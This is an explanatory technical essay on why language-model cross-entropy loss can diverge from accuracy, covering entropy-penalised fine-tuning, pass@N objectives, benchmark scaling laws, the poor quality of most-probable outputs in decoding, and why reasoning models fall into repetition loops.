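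Accuracy can improve a lot while the loss barely changes. Suppose a solution of 200 tokens depends on ten decisive ones. If the model gets each of these right with probability 0.9, it solves the problem 35% of the time. At 0.98 per token, it succeeds 82% of the time. This improvement lowers the loss by 0.85 nats in total, or 0.004 nats per token, and slightly worse prediction of the wording in the other 190 tokens would cancel that reduction.

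### Many correct solutions, one demonstration

Fine-tuning data for mathematics and programming often contain a single worked solution per problem, although the verifier accepts any solution that works. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, study this situation. They define the verifier risk of a model *q* as the probability that its output falls outside the set *C<sub>x</sub>* of correct outputs, averaged over questions *x*:

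$$R(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y\notin C_x} q(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the solution in the data. If answers 1 and 2 are correct, answer 3 is wrong, and the data contain only answer 1, then the distributions (½, ½, 0) and (½, 0, ½) have the same loss. But the verifier risk, which is the probability of generating a wrong answer, is 0 for the first distribution and ½ for the second.

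More examples would separate these two, since answer 2 would eventually turn up. Dhanakshirur and colleagues construct a case in which a larger sample need not help. There are arbitrarily many questions, and each has the same three possible answers. The person who writes the demonstrations picks answer 1 or 2 by the toss of a coin. The learner can choose this true distribution or a distribution that favours one of the correct answers, with a separate choice of favourite for every question:

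| | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 2 (correct) | Answer 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Favouring answer 1 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Favouring answer 2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose every question in the sample is different. For each one, the learner can set the favourite to the answer that appears in the data. Each of these answers then has a probability of 5/8 and a loss of 0.47 nats, compared with 1/2 and 0.69 nats under the true distribution. Minimising cross-entropy on the sample therefore never selects the true distribution. On every question, the selected model gives a wrong answer a quarter of the time, even though the data contain no wrong answers and the learner could have chosen the true distribution.

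More examples do not help as long as the questions rarely repeat. With *m* examples and a pool of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 equally likely questions, the chance that no question repeats stays above one in eight however large *m* is. Dhanakshirur and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy minimisation fails to "PAC-learn" (probably approximately correct) this class of models, so no sample size is enough for every possible pool of questions.

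The cause is overfitting. On new questions, the selected model's favourite answer matches the demonstrated one only half the time, so its expected loss is 1.27 nats, against 0.69 for the true distribution. Held-out cross-entropy would therefore rank the two correctly, and repeated questions in the training data would also help. If a question occurs twice with different answers, the selected model's loss on the pair is 1.16 nats higher than the true distribution's, which outweighs its gain on five questions that occur once. The counterexample shows that training loss can favour the worse model when the model is very flexible and each problem has only one demonstration. It does not show that cross-entropy over the whole population would do so.

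A restrictive model family adds a problem that unlimited data cannot fix. Nirmit Joshi and colleagues showed in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) that minimising cross-entropy does not always minimise verifier risk when no model in the family reproduces the demonstrator. For example, if a verifier rejects junk, then of the two imperfect models at the start of the previous section, the one with the better likelihood has a verifier risk of 0.2 and the other has a risk of 0.01.

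Joshi and colleagues propose learning the verifier instead of the demonstrator. Their algorithm keeps a "version space", the set of correctness rules consistent with the demonstrations. If the true rule is among them, any answer that they all accept must be correct, so the learner does not need to know how often people choose it. Dhanakshirur and colleagues find the theoretical case compelling but point out that the algorithm is generally intractable to compute and does not build on what a pretrained model has already learnt.

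### Penalising entropy during fine-tuning

Dhanakshirur and colleagues propose keeping cross-entropy and adding a penalty for spreading probability over many outputs. In the counterexample, the true distribution gives non-zero probability to two answers and its competitors to three, so a penalty of more than 0.22 nats per such answer would reverse the choice in favor of the true distribution. They prove that learning succeeds with this kind of penalty if it grows with the sample size, provided the models in the class allow only finitely many patterns of possible answers and give each possible answer at least a fixed minimum probability.

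Neither counting outputs nor differentiating the count is practical for a language model. They therefore use the entropy *H* of each next-token distribution as a substitute:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log q_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,H\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In the counterexample, the true distribution has an entropy of 0.69 nats and its competitors have 0.90, so its loss is lower than theirs once the weight on the entropy penalty, λ, exceeds about 1.08. But entropy does not depend on which answers are correct, so the distributions (½, ½, 0) and (½, 0, ½) still have the same loss with the penalty added. The penalty also moves the optimum away from the data. With λ = 1, a fully flexible model of writers who choose "tea" 70% of the time would write it about 90% of the time.

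Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested the penalty on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MBPP (short Python tasks) and MATH (competition problems). They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, with LoRA, a method that freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it. The training sets had 1,000 problems for GSM8K and MATH and 300 for MBPP. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, with the best λ in each case:

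| Benchmark and model size | Greedy, cross-entropy | Greedy, with penalty | Sampled, cross-entropy | Sampled, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1 | 58.2 | 38.3 | 57.3 |
| MBPP, 1.5 billion | 52.7 | 57.1 | 42.2 | 52.4 |
| MATH, 7 billion | 42.0 | 47.2 | 37.0 | 46.8 |

On GSM8K, accuracy was still rising at λ = 8, the largest penalty tested. On MBPP, it peaked at λ = 1, and at λ = 6 it was 53.8%, almost back to its starting level. The best penalty strength therefore depends on the task. Each figure in the table is the best of several results, selected on the test problems themselves. MBPP and MATH had only 200 test problems each, so the gain on MATH amounts to about ten problems. Still, on all three benchmarks, every non-zero penalty gave higher average accuracy than plain cross-entropy.

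The gains are about twice as large under sampling at a temperature of 0.8. Dhanakshirur and colleagues expected this, because sampling is affected by all the probability on wrong outputs and greedy decoding mostly is not. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that a model with lower entropy behaves like the old model at a lower temperature. The table gives this explanation some support. Switching the ordinary model from sampling to greedy decoding raises its GSM8K score by 10.9 points without any retraining, and on MBPP the ordinary model with greedy decoding slightly beats the penalised model with sampling. The greedy results are better evidence for the method, since changing the temperature cannot alter the most probable token.

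A control experiment removed the worked solutions from GSM8K and trained the model to output only the final number, so each problem had one acceptable output. If the penalty works by removing probability from wrong alternatives to many correct solutions, it should have no effect here. Accuracy was 11.2% without the penalty, showed no reliable gain at any strength, and fell to 5.6% at λ = 8. These results fit that explanation, but they also fit the idea that sharpening helps when the model's preferred output is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong, as it was here.

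The experiments match the theorem less closely than the proofs suggest. The theorem concerns a family of entropy measures, indexed by a number α, in the limit where α approaches zero and the measure counts possible outputs. In the experiments, values of α between 0.5 and 2 worked about equally well (α = 1 is ordinary entropy). There was no clear gain with α = 0.1, and with α = 0.25 and a strong penalty, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 18.8%. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so a strict count would be the same for every model. Dhanakshirur and colleagues also report no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so the penalty may have improved the models, or it may only have limited the damage from training a capable model on a thousand solutions written in a style other than its own.

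### When the user can try several times

An entropy penalty suits a user who takes one answer. If a verifier can check many samples, variety becomes valuable. Let *p* be the total probability that a model gives to acceptable outputs for a question. All of *N* independent samples fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and so

$$\text{pass@}N=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

averaged over questions. The hedging and confident models change places under this measure. The table below adds an overtrained model, which gives the right answer 0.99 on 62% of new questions and 0.001 on the rest.

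| Model | Loss on new questions | Greedy accuracy | pass@1 (sampled) | pass@5 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.71 | 0% | 49% | 97% | 100% |
| Confident | 1.26 | 60% | 56% | 69% | 99.8% |
| Overtrained | 2.63 | 62% | 61% | 62% | 66% |

Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by pass@5, and the reverse of the order by greedy accuracy. The overtrained model is slightly more accurate than the confident model on the first attempt, but it solves a third fewer problems when each model gets a hundred attempts.

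Cross-entropy training can push a model in this direction. Each further pass over a small set of demonstrations lowers the training loss by moving the probability of the demonstrated answers closer to one, and the model may then be just as certain on new questions, including those it gets wrong. Feng Chen, Allan Raventos and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found that cross-entropy training lowers pass@*N* in mathematics. They attributed this to overconfidence and designed a loss matched to pass@*N*. The direct way to build such a loss is to take the logarithm of the chance that at least one sample succeeds:

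$$\ell_N=-\log\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

With *N* = 1 this is cross-entropy on the total probability of acceptable outputs. Its gradient equals that of −log *p* multiplied by

$$\frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For *N* = 10, the factor is 0.96 when *p* is 0.01 but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.5. Training therefore has almost no effect on questions the model would very probably solve in ten attempts, and concentrates on those it would probably miss. TaiLr, the total-variation method from the previous section, instead gives the least weight to outputs with low probability under the model.

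So one line of work improves mathematical reasoning by lowering a model's entropy and another by limiting its confidence. They don't contradict each other, because one measures a single attempt and the other measures many. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested only single attempts and leave open whether their penalty helps or hurts when the user draws many samples. A fine-tuning loss can thus be good or bad only relative to a decoding rule and a number of attempts. (Training on the verifier's verdicts by reinforcement learning requires the same choice.)

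### Pretraining loss as a predictor of benchmark scores

Given all this, pretraining loss often predicts accuracy surprisingly well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and measured accuracy on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They fitted S-shaped curves to predict accuracy from each of several measures, including the loss on evaluation text and the log-probability of the correct answer. All the measures predicted accuracy about equally well, with *R*² above 0.95, meaning that each accounted for more than 95% of the variance in accuracy.

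Their main result, however, avoids the loss. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they relate accuracy *Q*, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, directly to the amount of computation *C* used in training:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*A* and α are constants for each benchmark (this α is unrelated to the entropy measures above). If α were 0.3, ten times the computation would halve −log *Q*, so successive tenfold increases would raise a score of 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%.

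Krajewski and colleagues compared this direct law with the more usual indirect method, which predicts loss from computation and then accuracy from loss. They fitted both on smaller runs and tested them on larger ones. The direct law had a mean relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the indirect method. They attribute the difference to compounding, because any error in the predicted loss passes through a second fitted curve. Where that curve is steep, a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy.

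The close fits also depend on keeping the training recipe fixed. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4, a corpus of web text, instead of their mixture of web text, code and mathematics, general benchmarks still improved predictably with computation, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A falling loss on web text therefore did not indicate progress in programming. Even with a fixed recipe, the S-shaped version of the indirect method had a typical error of 1.7 percentage points on the runs used to fit it, so a model with slightly lower loss than another could easily score a point or two worse.

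Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, a paper on training very deep transformers, report exceptions of about this size. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters each on the same 250 billion tokens. One was deep and narrow, with 512 layers, and the other had 128 layers of twice the width. The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss, yet the averages over 14 benchmarks were almost equal:

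| | Deep and narrow | Wide (lower loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 64.9 | 65.9 |

The wide model did better at predicting words and continuations, the tasks closest to its training objective, while the deep model did better at mathematics. One would expect this if the extra width improved predictions of the many ordinary tokens and the extra depth improved predictions of the few decisive ones. In a second comparison, at a low learning rate, a standard model had a slightly lower training loss than Chen and Wei's new architecture but also a lower average score, 49.5 against 50.5.

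Neither case is strong evidence on its own. Chen and Wei give one result per configuration, and the lead on HumanEval is two of its 164 problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of a difference between two such scores is almost 2 points, and a lead of 2.8 could be luck. The deep and wide models also had different learning rates. The comparison does show that a clear advantage in training loss brought no visible advantage in average accuracy. This is a weaker finding than a reversal, but it is still a problem for anyone who chooses architectures by loss.

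Predicting text better can lower a model's score on some measures of correctness. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's predictions are logically consistent. For example, a model that accepts "dog" as a completion of "A golden retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of such implications satisfied better than chance fell from 79.7% for the 270-million-parameter model to 45.2% for the 12-billion-parameter model. The larger models more often gave the specific word a higher probability than the general one. People probably do write "dog" there more often than "mammal", so a model may score lower on this test because it predicts text more accurately. Richardson and colleagues compared model sizes, not losses, and they warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

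### Coverage as the link between loss and accuracy

Loss tracks accuracy well in some comparisons and poorly in others because different things vary in them. Within one training recipe, more computation improves predictions of both the wording and the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct. Loss therefore falls as accuracy rises, even though most of the loss comes from tokens that do not affect accuracy. Changing the data, the network's shape or the number of passes over a small fine-tuning set can improve predictions for one group of tokens without the other, and the total loss is then not enough to determine which group improved.

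*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes measuring coverage, the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, however they are worded. Its theoretical analysis finds that coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and for methods such as best-of-*N*, which draws *N* responses and keeps the best. A model with a coverage of 0.01 on a problem has a 95% chance of producing at least one good response in 300 samples, whereas a model with zero coverage never produces one, however low its loss on other text.

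The analysis also explains why likelihood training works as well as it does. Next-token prediction implicitly leads to good coverage, and coverage generalises from limited data faster than cross-entropy, partly because it does not depend on response length in the same way. In the synonym example, doubling the solution's length would double the divergence from 51 to 102 nats but leave coverage unchanged. The paper therefore includes ways to choose models and training checkpoints that aim for good coverage instead of low cross-entropy.

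A model with high coverage can still get its first answer wrong. The hedging model has a coverage of 0.49 on every question, so five samples contain at least one right answer 97% of the time, but greedy decoding gets every question wrong.

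## Why the most probable output is often a bad one

When outputs are long, the most probable one, which greedy decoding and beam search approximate, can be quite unlike anything in the data, even if the model matches the data distribution perfectly.

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and flip it 100 times. Heads is the likelier result on every flip, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable:

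$$\frac{0.6^{100}}{0.6^{60}\times 0.4^{40}}=1.5^{40}\approx 1.1\times 10^{7}$$

But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ different sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they make up 8% of all draws. About 97% of draws have between 50 and 70 heads, and 100 heads will in practice never occur. Nearly all draws fall in the typical set, which Aboulalaâ explains is where the surprisal per token is close to the entropy. This coin has an entropy of 0.67 nats per flip, but the all-heads sequence has a surprisal of only 0.51 nats per flip, so it is outside the typical set.

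Whether the all-heads sequence is a bad output depends on how it is scored. It is the best possible forecast of 100 new flips, since it matches 60 of them on average, while a random draw matches 52. But it is useless as an imitation of the coin because it contains no tails. Doing arithmetic is like forecasting the flips, while writing a story is more like imitating the coin.

Text has the same structure because many good outputs share the probability. If a writer has two equally good options at each of 20 words, a perfect model must divide its probability among about a million wordings. Each gets at most about 1 in a million, so any other output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will outrank them all. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example from a Chinese-to-English translation model. For a headline about a bomb that killed four people in Thailand, the model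 gave an empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700. Its most probable twelve-token translation, which was fluent and correct, had a probability of about 1 in 15,000.

### Empty translations

Researchers discovered empty modes in machine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with a standard transformer. Because beam search can miss the mode, they wrote a search that always finds it. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can drop any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best finished one.

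| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable output was an empty translation for just over half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. In three other networks, it was empty for 26% to 48% of sentences. Beam search gave good translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable output, which Stahlberg and Byrne took as evidence of a serious fault in the model.

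The most probable translations were bad mainly because of their length. When exact search had to produce a translation as long as the one from beam search, both methods scored 37.0 on the roughly half of the test set used for this comparison, so high probability did not lower the score once the length was right.

### What samples from translation models look like

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) argues that a model's most probable output is a poor summary of what it has learnt. Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, in both directions, and compared plain samples, beam-search outputs and human translations. The samples were mostly close to the human translations in length, word frequencies and word order. The beam-search outputs were usually too short and differed more from the human translations on nearly every measure.

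The probability was also spread over a very large number of translations. On sentences held out from the training data, 1,000 samples covered an average of 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On Nepali and Sinhala test sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1%. For 3% to 33% of sentences, the 1,000 samples included an empty translation, usually only once. So the most probable output can still have a probability of only about one in a thousand.

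However, the samples were not better translations. On METEOR, another score for overlap with a reference, single samples averaged 25.9 on the held-out sentences and beam search 29.4. Translation is partly a forecasting task, and a random draw is a poor forecast. Eikema and Aziz therefore used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws *S* samples and returns the one that agrees best with the others:

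$$\hat y=\arg\max_{h}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\big(y^{(s)},h\big)$$

The function *u* measures similarity, and *h* ranges over the samples. An empty translation resembles none of the other samples, so it is not selected, however high its own probability. With 30 samples and METEOR as *u*, the method scored 30.2, slightly above beam search. This comparison favored the method because METEOR was used both to select and to grade the output. Even so, the method scored below beam search on the German test sets, 34.4 to 37.1.

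### Human text is less probable than beam-search text

The mode is even worse for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter language model, the opening words of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They measured the perplexity of every text under GPT-2. The table also gives HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when generated text is harder to tell from human text.

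| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | HUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.67 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.97 |

The human text's perplexity of 12.38 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 8% per token, and the beam-search text's 1.48 corresponds to 68%. Beam-search text was therefore far more predictable than human text, and much of it consisted of loops. With a beam width of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt, which is the equivalent of an empty translation in open-ended generation.

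Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is less probable than a model's most probable output because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but the gap can arise even when nobody is trying to be informative. For example, typical sequences of flips from a biased coin are also less probable than the most probable sequence.

### Why plain sampling fails too

Plain sampling has the opposite weakness, because it sometimes picks tokens that make no sense. Suppose a model gives such tokens a total probability of 1% at each step. The chance that a 200-token text contains none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so 87% of texts contain at least one, and the average text contains two. For nine texts in ten to contain none, the total would have to be about 0.05%. This is hard with a large vocabulary, because 40,000 senseless tokens with a probability of one in four million each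 add up to 1%. Holtzman and colleagues call this part of the distribution the "unreliable tail".

One bad token can spoil the whole output. In an example from *Control the Temperature* (2025), a model solves a school mathematics problem correctly with greedy decoding, but replacing one number in the solution with a less probable one leads to a wrong answer.

The perplexities above show that the problem here was in GPT-2 itself, because plain sampling adds no distortion. If GPT-2 matched the distribution of human text, its plain samples would have the same average perplexity as human text. Their perplexity was 22.73 instead of 12.38, a difference of 0.61 nats per token. One would expect an excess of improbable tokens from an objective that penalises spreading probability only lightly.

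Noisy training data can lead to bad samples even when the model is perfect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The mode has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable one. Searching for the mode would help here, as it does for the coin forecast.

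Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to remove the tail of improbable tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps the same number of tokens at every step, although the number of reasonable continuations may fall from hundreds to one between steps. Nucleus sampling instead keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. If one token has a probability of 0.97, a threshold of 0.95 keeps only that token, whereas top-*k* with *k* = 40 also keeps 39 others. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a non-zero probability in the true distribution.

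Truncation also removes good words. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often human writers of fiction, news and encyclopedia articles had chosen a token that truncation would have ruled out. Across five open models, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 excluded about 8% of the writers' tokens, or 16 in a text of 200. The models gave all the excluded tokens together about 8% of the probability, so the total was roughly right, but they may have divided it wrongly among those tokens. A fixed floor, which kept every token with a probability of at least 0.0003, excluded 4.2% of human choices, against 8.8% for nucleus sampling in the same comparison, with nearly the same average number of candidates.

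### Is the decoding rule or the training to blame?

Eikema and Aziz argue that many of the known defects of translation models come from searching for the most probable output, and that critics have wrongly blamed likelihood training. Holtzman and colleagues likewise call maximising probability the wrong goal for open-ended text. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, an essay written after GPT-2 appeared, instead blames the training objective. It argues that an ideal model's most probable output would be the most probable English text, and that such a model would already account for how rarely people write bland repetition.

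The coin example shows that this inference is wrong. A perfect model of the coin ranks 100 heads first, although the sequence practically never occurs. The mode only has to be more probable than any other single output. A 200-token passage with the perplexity of beam-search text has a probability of around 10⁻³⁴. No corpus is large enough to show that this probability is too high, and a broken web page could easily produce the same loop more often than that.

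Yoshida and colleagues make this argument precise. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples is replaced by one of ten bad outputs, chosen at random. If an input has 20 equally good outputs, a perfect model still has a good mode as long as ε is below one third. For a scientific abstract that could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, the limit is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10}<\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2^{100}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon<7.9\times10^{-30}$$

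Suppose a model gives one bad output a probability of one in a trillion, and every good output is less likely than that. The most probable output is then bad, but sampling from the model would produce it only about once in a trillion draws.

Their experiments with exact search fit this account. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The figures were 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further by maximum likelihood on complete answers to instructions. Changing the data, but not the objective, removed most of the problem. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable output was a placeholder for "no output", the kind of low-variety junk expected under this account.

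But the coin example shows only that a bad mode can arise without any modelling error. *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) cites a finding that translation models rank empty outputs above human translations even when the training data contain no empty ones, so noisy data cannot be the whole explanation. Eikema hypothesises that generalisation contributes, but reports no experiments. On this account, most contexts occur only once in the data, so a network must treat different contexts as alike to learn from them, and this spreads probability over continuations that fit only some of those contexts. In grammatical error correction, where few outputs are acceptable, modes are usually good.

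A bad mode is therefore weak evidence against likelihood training, because a model that fits the data exactly can have one too. Bad samples drawn directly from the model are better evidence of a poor fit if the data are clean, but the cause could be the objective, the network or a shortage of data.

### Whether newer models still have this problem

If the coin landed heads 99% of the time, 37% of all draws would be 100 heads, so the mode would be a typical output. Fine-tuning similarly concentrates a language model's probability on fewer outputs. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the effective number of choices at each step. It is 1.96 for the 60% coin and 1.06 for the 99% coin. In the Llama models they tested, training to follow instructions and human preferences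 reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. The decoding rule matters less when so few choices remain. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), 13 language models averaged robustness scores of 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with temperature sampling on programming tasks.

Searching harder for probable text still doesn't seem to help. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search over whole reasoning steps with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. At each stage the search kept the four best of sixteen candidates. When it ranked them by the model's own perplexity, accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less for Qwen and fell by 5.4 for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. With a separately trained scorer, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Their explanation is that picking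 the maximum of many noisy scores favours candidates whose scores are too high by luck. With *n* candidates, of which one is correct, and noise of standard deviation σ, the best wrong candidate gains about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

or 2.3σ for sixteen candidates. The losses for Llama and Mistral are less certain than the gains, since Llama's standard error at this width was 3.4 points.

Some recent models perform poorly even with greedy decoding. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, average accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which writes out long chains of reasoning, scored 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding because it repeated itself endlessly. Its outputs could run to 32,768 tokens, twelve times the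 limit for Qwen2.5-Math, so it also had far more room for repetition.

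## Why language models fall into repetition

A language model can start looping when repeating an earlier step becomes more probable than any single new continuation. Greedy decoding then chooses the repeat, and each repeat usually makes the next one more probable. Loops start and persist for different reasons, so a remedy that addresses one cause may do little about the other.

### How a loop starts

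Maximum-likelihood training can make a model prefer repetition even when its data do not, as Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, show with a small proposition. Suppose that at some point in a solution the data contain a step that makes progress with probability 1 − *p*, and an easy step that makes none, such as restating the problem, with probability *p*. There are *n* equally common kinds of situation, and each calls for a different progress step, while the easy step is the same in all of them. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart has to use one distribution *q* everywhere. Its expected log-likelihood is

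$$p\ln q_0+\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

where *q*₀ is the probability of the easy step. This is largest when *q* equals the average frequencies in the data, so the learner gives the easy step *p* and each progress step (1 − *p*)/*n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each progress step gets 0.14 and the easy step gets 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step, although 70% of the steps in the data are progress steps. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, greedy decoding takes it again. Three confusable steps are enough, since the easy step wins whenever *n* is larger than (1 − *p*)/*p*, here 2.33. The learner estimates the frequency of the easy step correctly, but greedy decoding compares that step with each progress step separately instead of with all of them combined.

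Pipis and colleagues looked for such learning errors in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Some of these models are "students" trained by maximum likelihood on text written by a larger "teacher". A student that copied its teacher's distribution exactly would loop as often as the teacher. They tested the models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

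| Model | Looping responses, greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion parameters (student) | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion (student) | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of both) | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |

The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to the harder problems and 13% of those to the easier ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easier problems, where they more often reached the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to write it down. The gap between student and teacher shows that the student has learnt the teacher's distribution badly, but the cause could be its size, too little training or a failure of optimisation.

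One response may illustrate the proposition. The 1.5-billion-parameter student had to pair up twelve letters and got stuck restating that the two letters of each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, used as the judge, found a useful new idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 32 and 8.

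### The star-graph experiments

Nobody can list all the steps a real reasoning model might take next, so Pipis and colleagues also built a task in which every possible step is known. Its graph is a star, with *n* separate paths leading from a central root node, each to its own leaf, and an added start node in front of the root. The model reads a shuffled list of the edges, along with the start node and a goal leaf, and must write a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each step goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Node labels are random, so the model cannot memorise routes.

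Only the choice at the root is hard, because every later node on a path has only one next node ahead of it. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had already found in 2024 that models trained on next-token prediction fail to learn this choice. That planning failure has its own causes. A model that guesses at the root assigns a probability of 0.14 to each of five paths and 0.30 to the jump back, as in the proposition.

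A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much like this. With five paths of four edges each, greedy decoding went back and forth between the start and the root and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With paths of two edges, the model learnt which path to take at the root, and greedy decoding no longer looped. The network was large enough to represent the right answer in both cases, so the failure on the longer paths came from optimisation rather than limited capacity.

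A second experiment produced loops without any hard choice. The training walks now picked a path at random, followed it to its leaf, and returned to the root if the leaf was wrong. The correct probability for each path was 0.2, and the model's errors were small, around 0.05, but they favored the same paths from one visit to the next. The top-ranked path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, and greedy decoding reached the goal in only 44% of cases. The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of visits, although greedy decoding never takes it, so the model was not simply copying its previous choice.

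This second result is weaker evidence about learning errors than the first. In a perfect model, the five paths would tie exactly, and a greedy decoder that broke ties in a fixed order would try the same wrong path forever. The problem there comes from using a deterministic rule on data that require random exploration.

### Why a higher temperature hides the error

Developers usually recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models, and in these tests it removed most loops. It cannot correct what the model has learnt, however. Raising every probability to the same power 1/*T* can narrow the gap between two steps but never reverse their order, as the table shows for a model that guesses among five paths:

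| Temperature | Jump back to start | Correct path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 17% | 17% |
| Data distribution | 30% | 70% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the model jumps back nine times in a row on average before it tries a path. At a temperature of 1, it rarely gets stuck, but it takes the correct path only one time in seven, compared with seven times in ten in the data. The model takes the correct path at most one time in six at any temperature.

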